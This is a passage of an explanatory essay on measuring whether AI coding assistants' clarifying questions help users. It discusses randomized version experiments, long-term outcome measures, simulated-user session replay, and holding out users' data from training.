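A company could find out whether questions help by randomly varying how readily its assistant asks them. Some companies already run such live experiments on other features. Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer this way and found that with the newer one, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code and dissatisfied replies were 3.13% less common. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes a test that sorts a design tool's users into 1,000 groups by a permanent code. A hundred groups receive the old version and a hundred the new one, and the researchers compare how often people export their designs and ask for corrections.

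Neither experiment varied how readily the assistant asked questions, but the same method would control for most of the confounders in the Claude Code study. A change in product features or the mix of users would affect both groups, so it couldn't by itself explain a difference between them. Keeping each person permanently on one version also lets researchers see how that person adapts to an assistant that asks more or less.

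A comparison of assistant versions would have to measure the finished work, such as whether the code is still in use a month later, and the time people spent answering questions and making corrections. Immediate acceptance is a poor substitute. *Is That Clear?* (2026) points out that answering an assistant's questions can make people feel understood, so they may check its answer less carefully even when it contains errors. The analysis should also include everyone assigned to each version, because people who find the questions annoying may leave.

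Replaying old sessions is a cheaper option. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) starts from a message in a real coding session, lets other agents continue from there, and has a simulated user reply to them, so researchers can compare several agents on the same person's task. Sixteen programmers who supplied their own sessions for a study said that about half of the simulated replies sounded like them and that 10–15% did not. The method still depends on the simulator in the most important case, when an agent asks something that the real person never had to answer.

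To test whether an assistant can help new people, a company would also have to keep some users' data out of training. Cursor can release a new version of Composer, trained on recent users' reactions, every five hours, so an improvement might come partly from learning the habits of the people in the experiment. If the company excluded a random group of users' data from training and then varied how readily the assistant asked them questions, it could measure the effect on people whose behaviour the assistant had never learned from. It could also report results separately for novices and experts, since an average could hide that a version helps one group and slows down the other.
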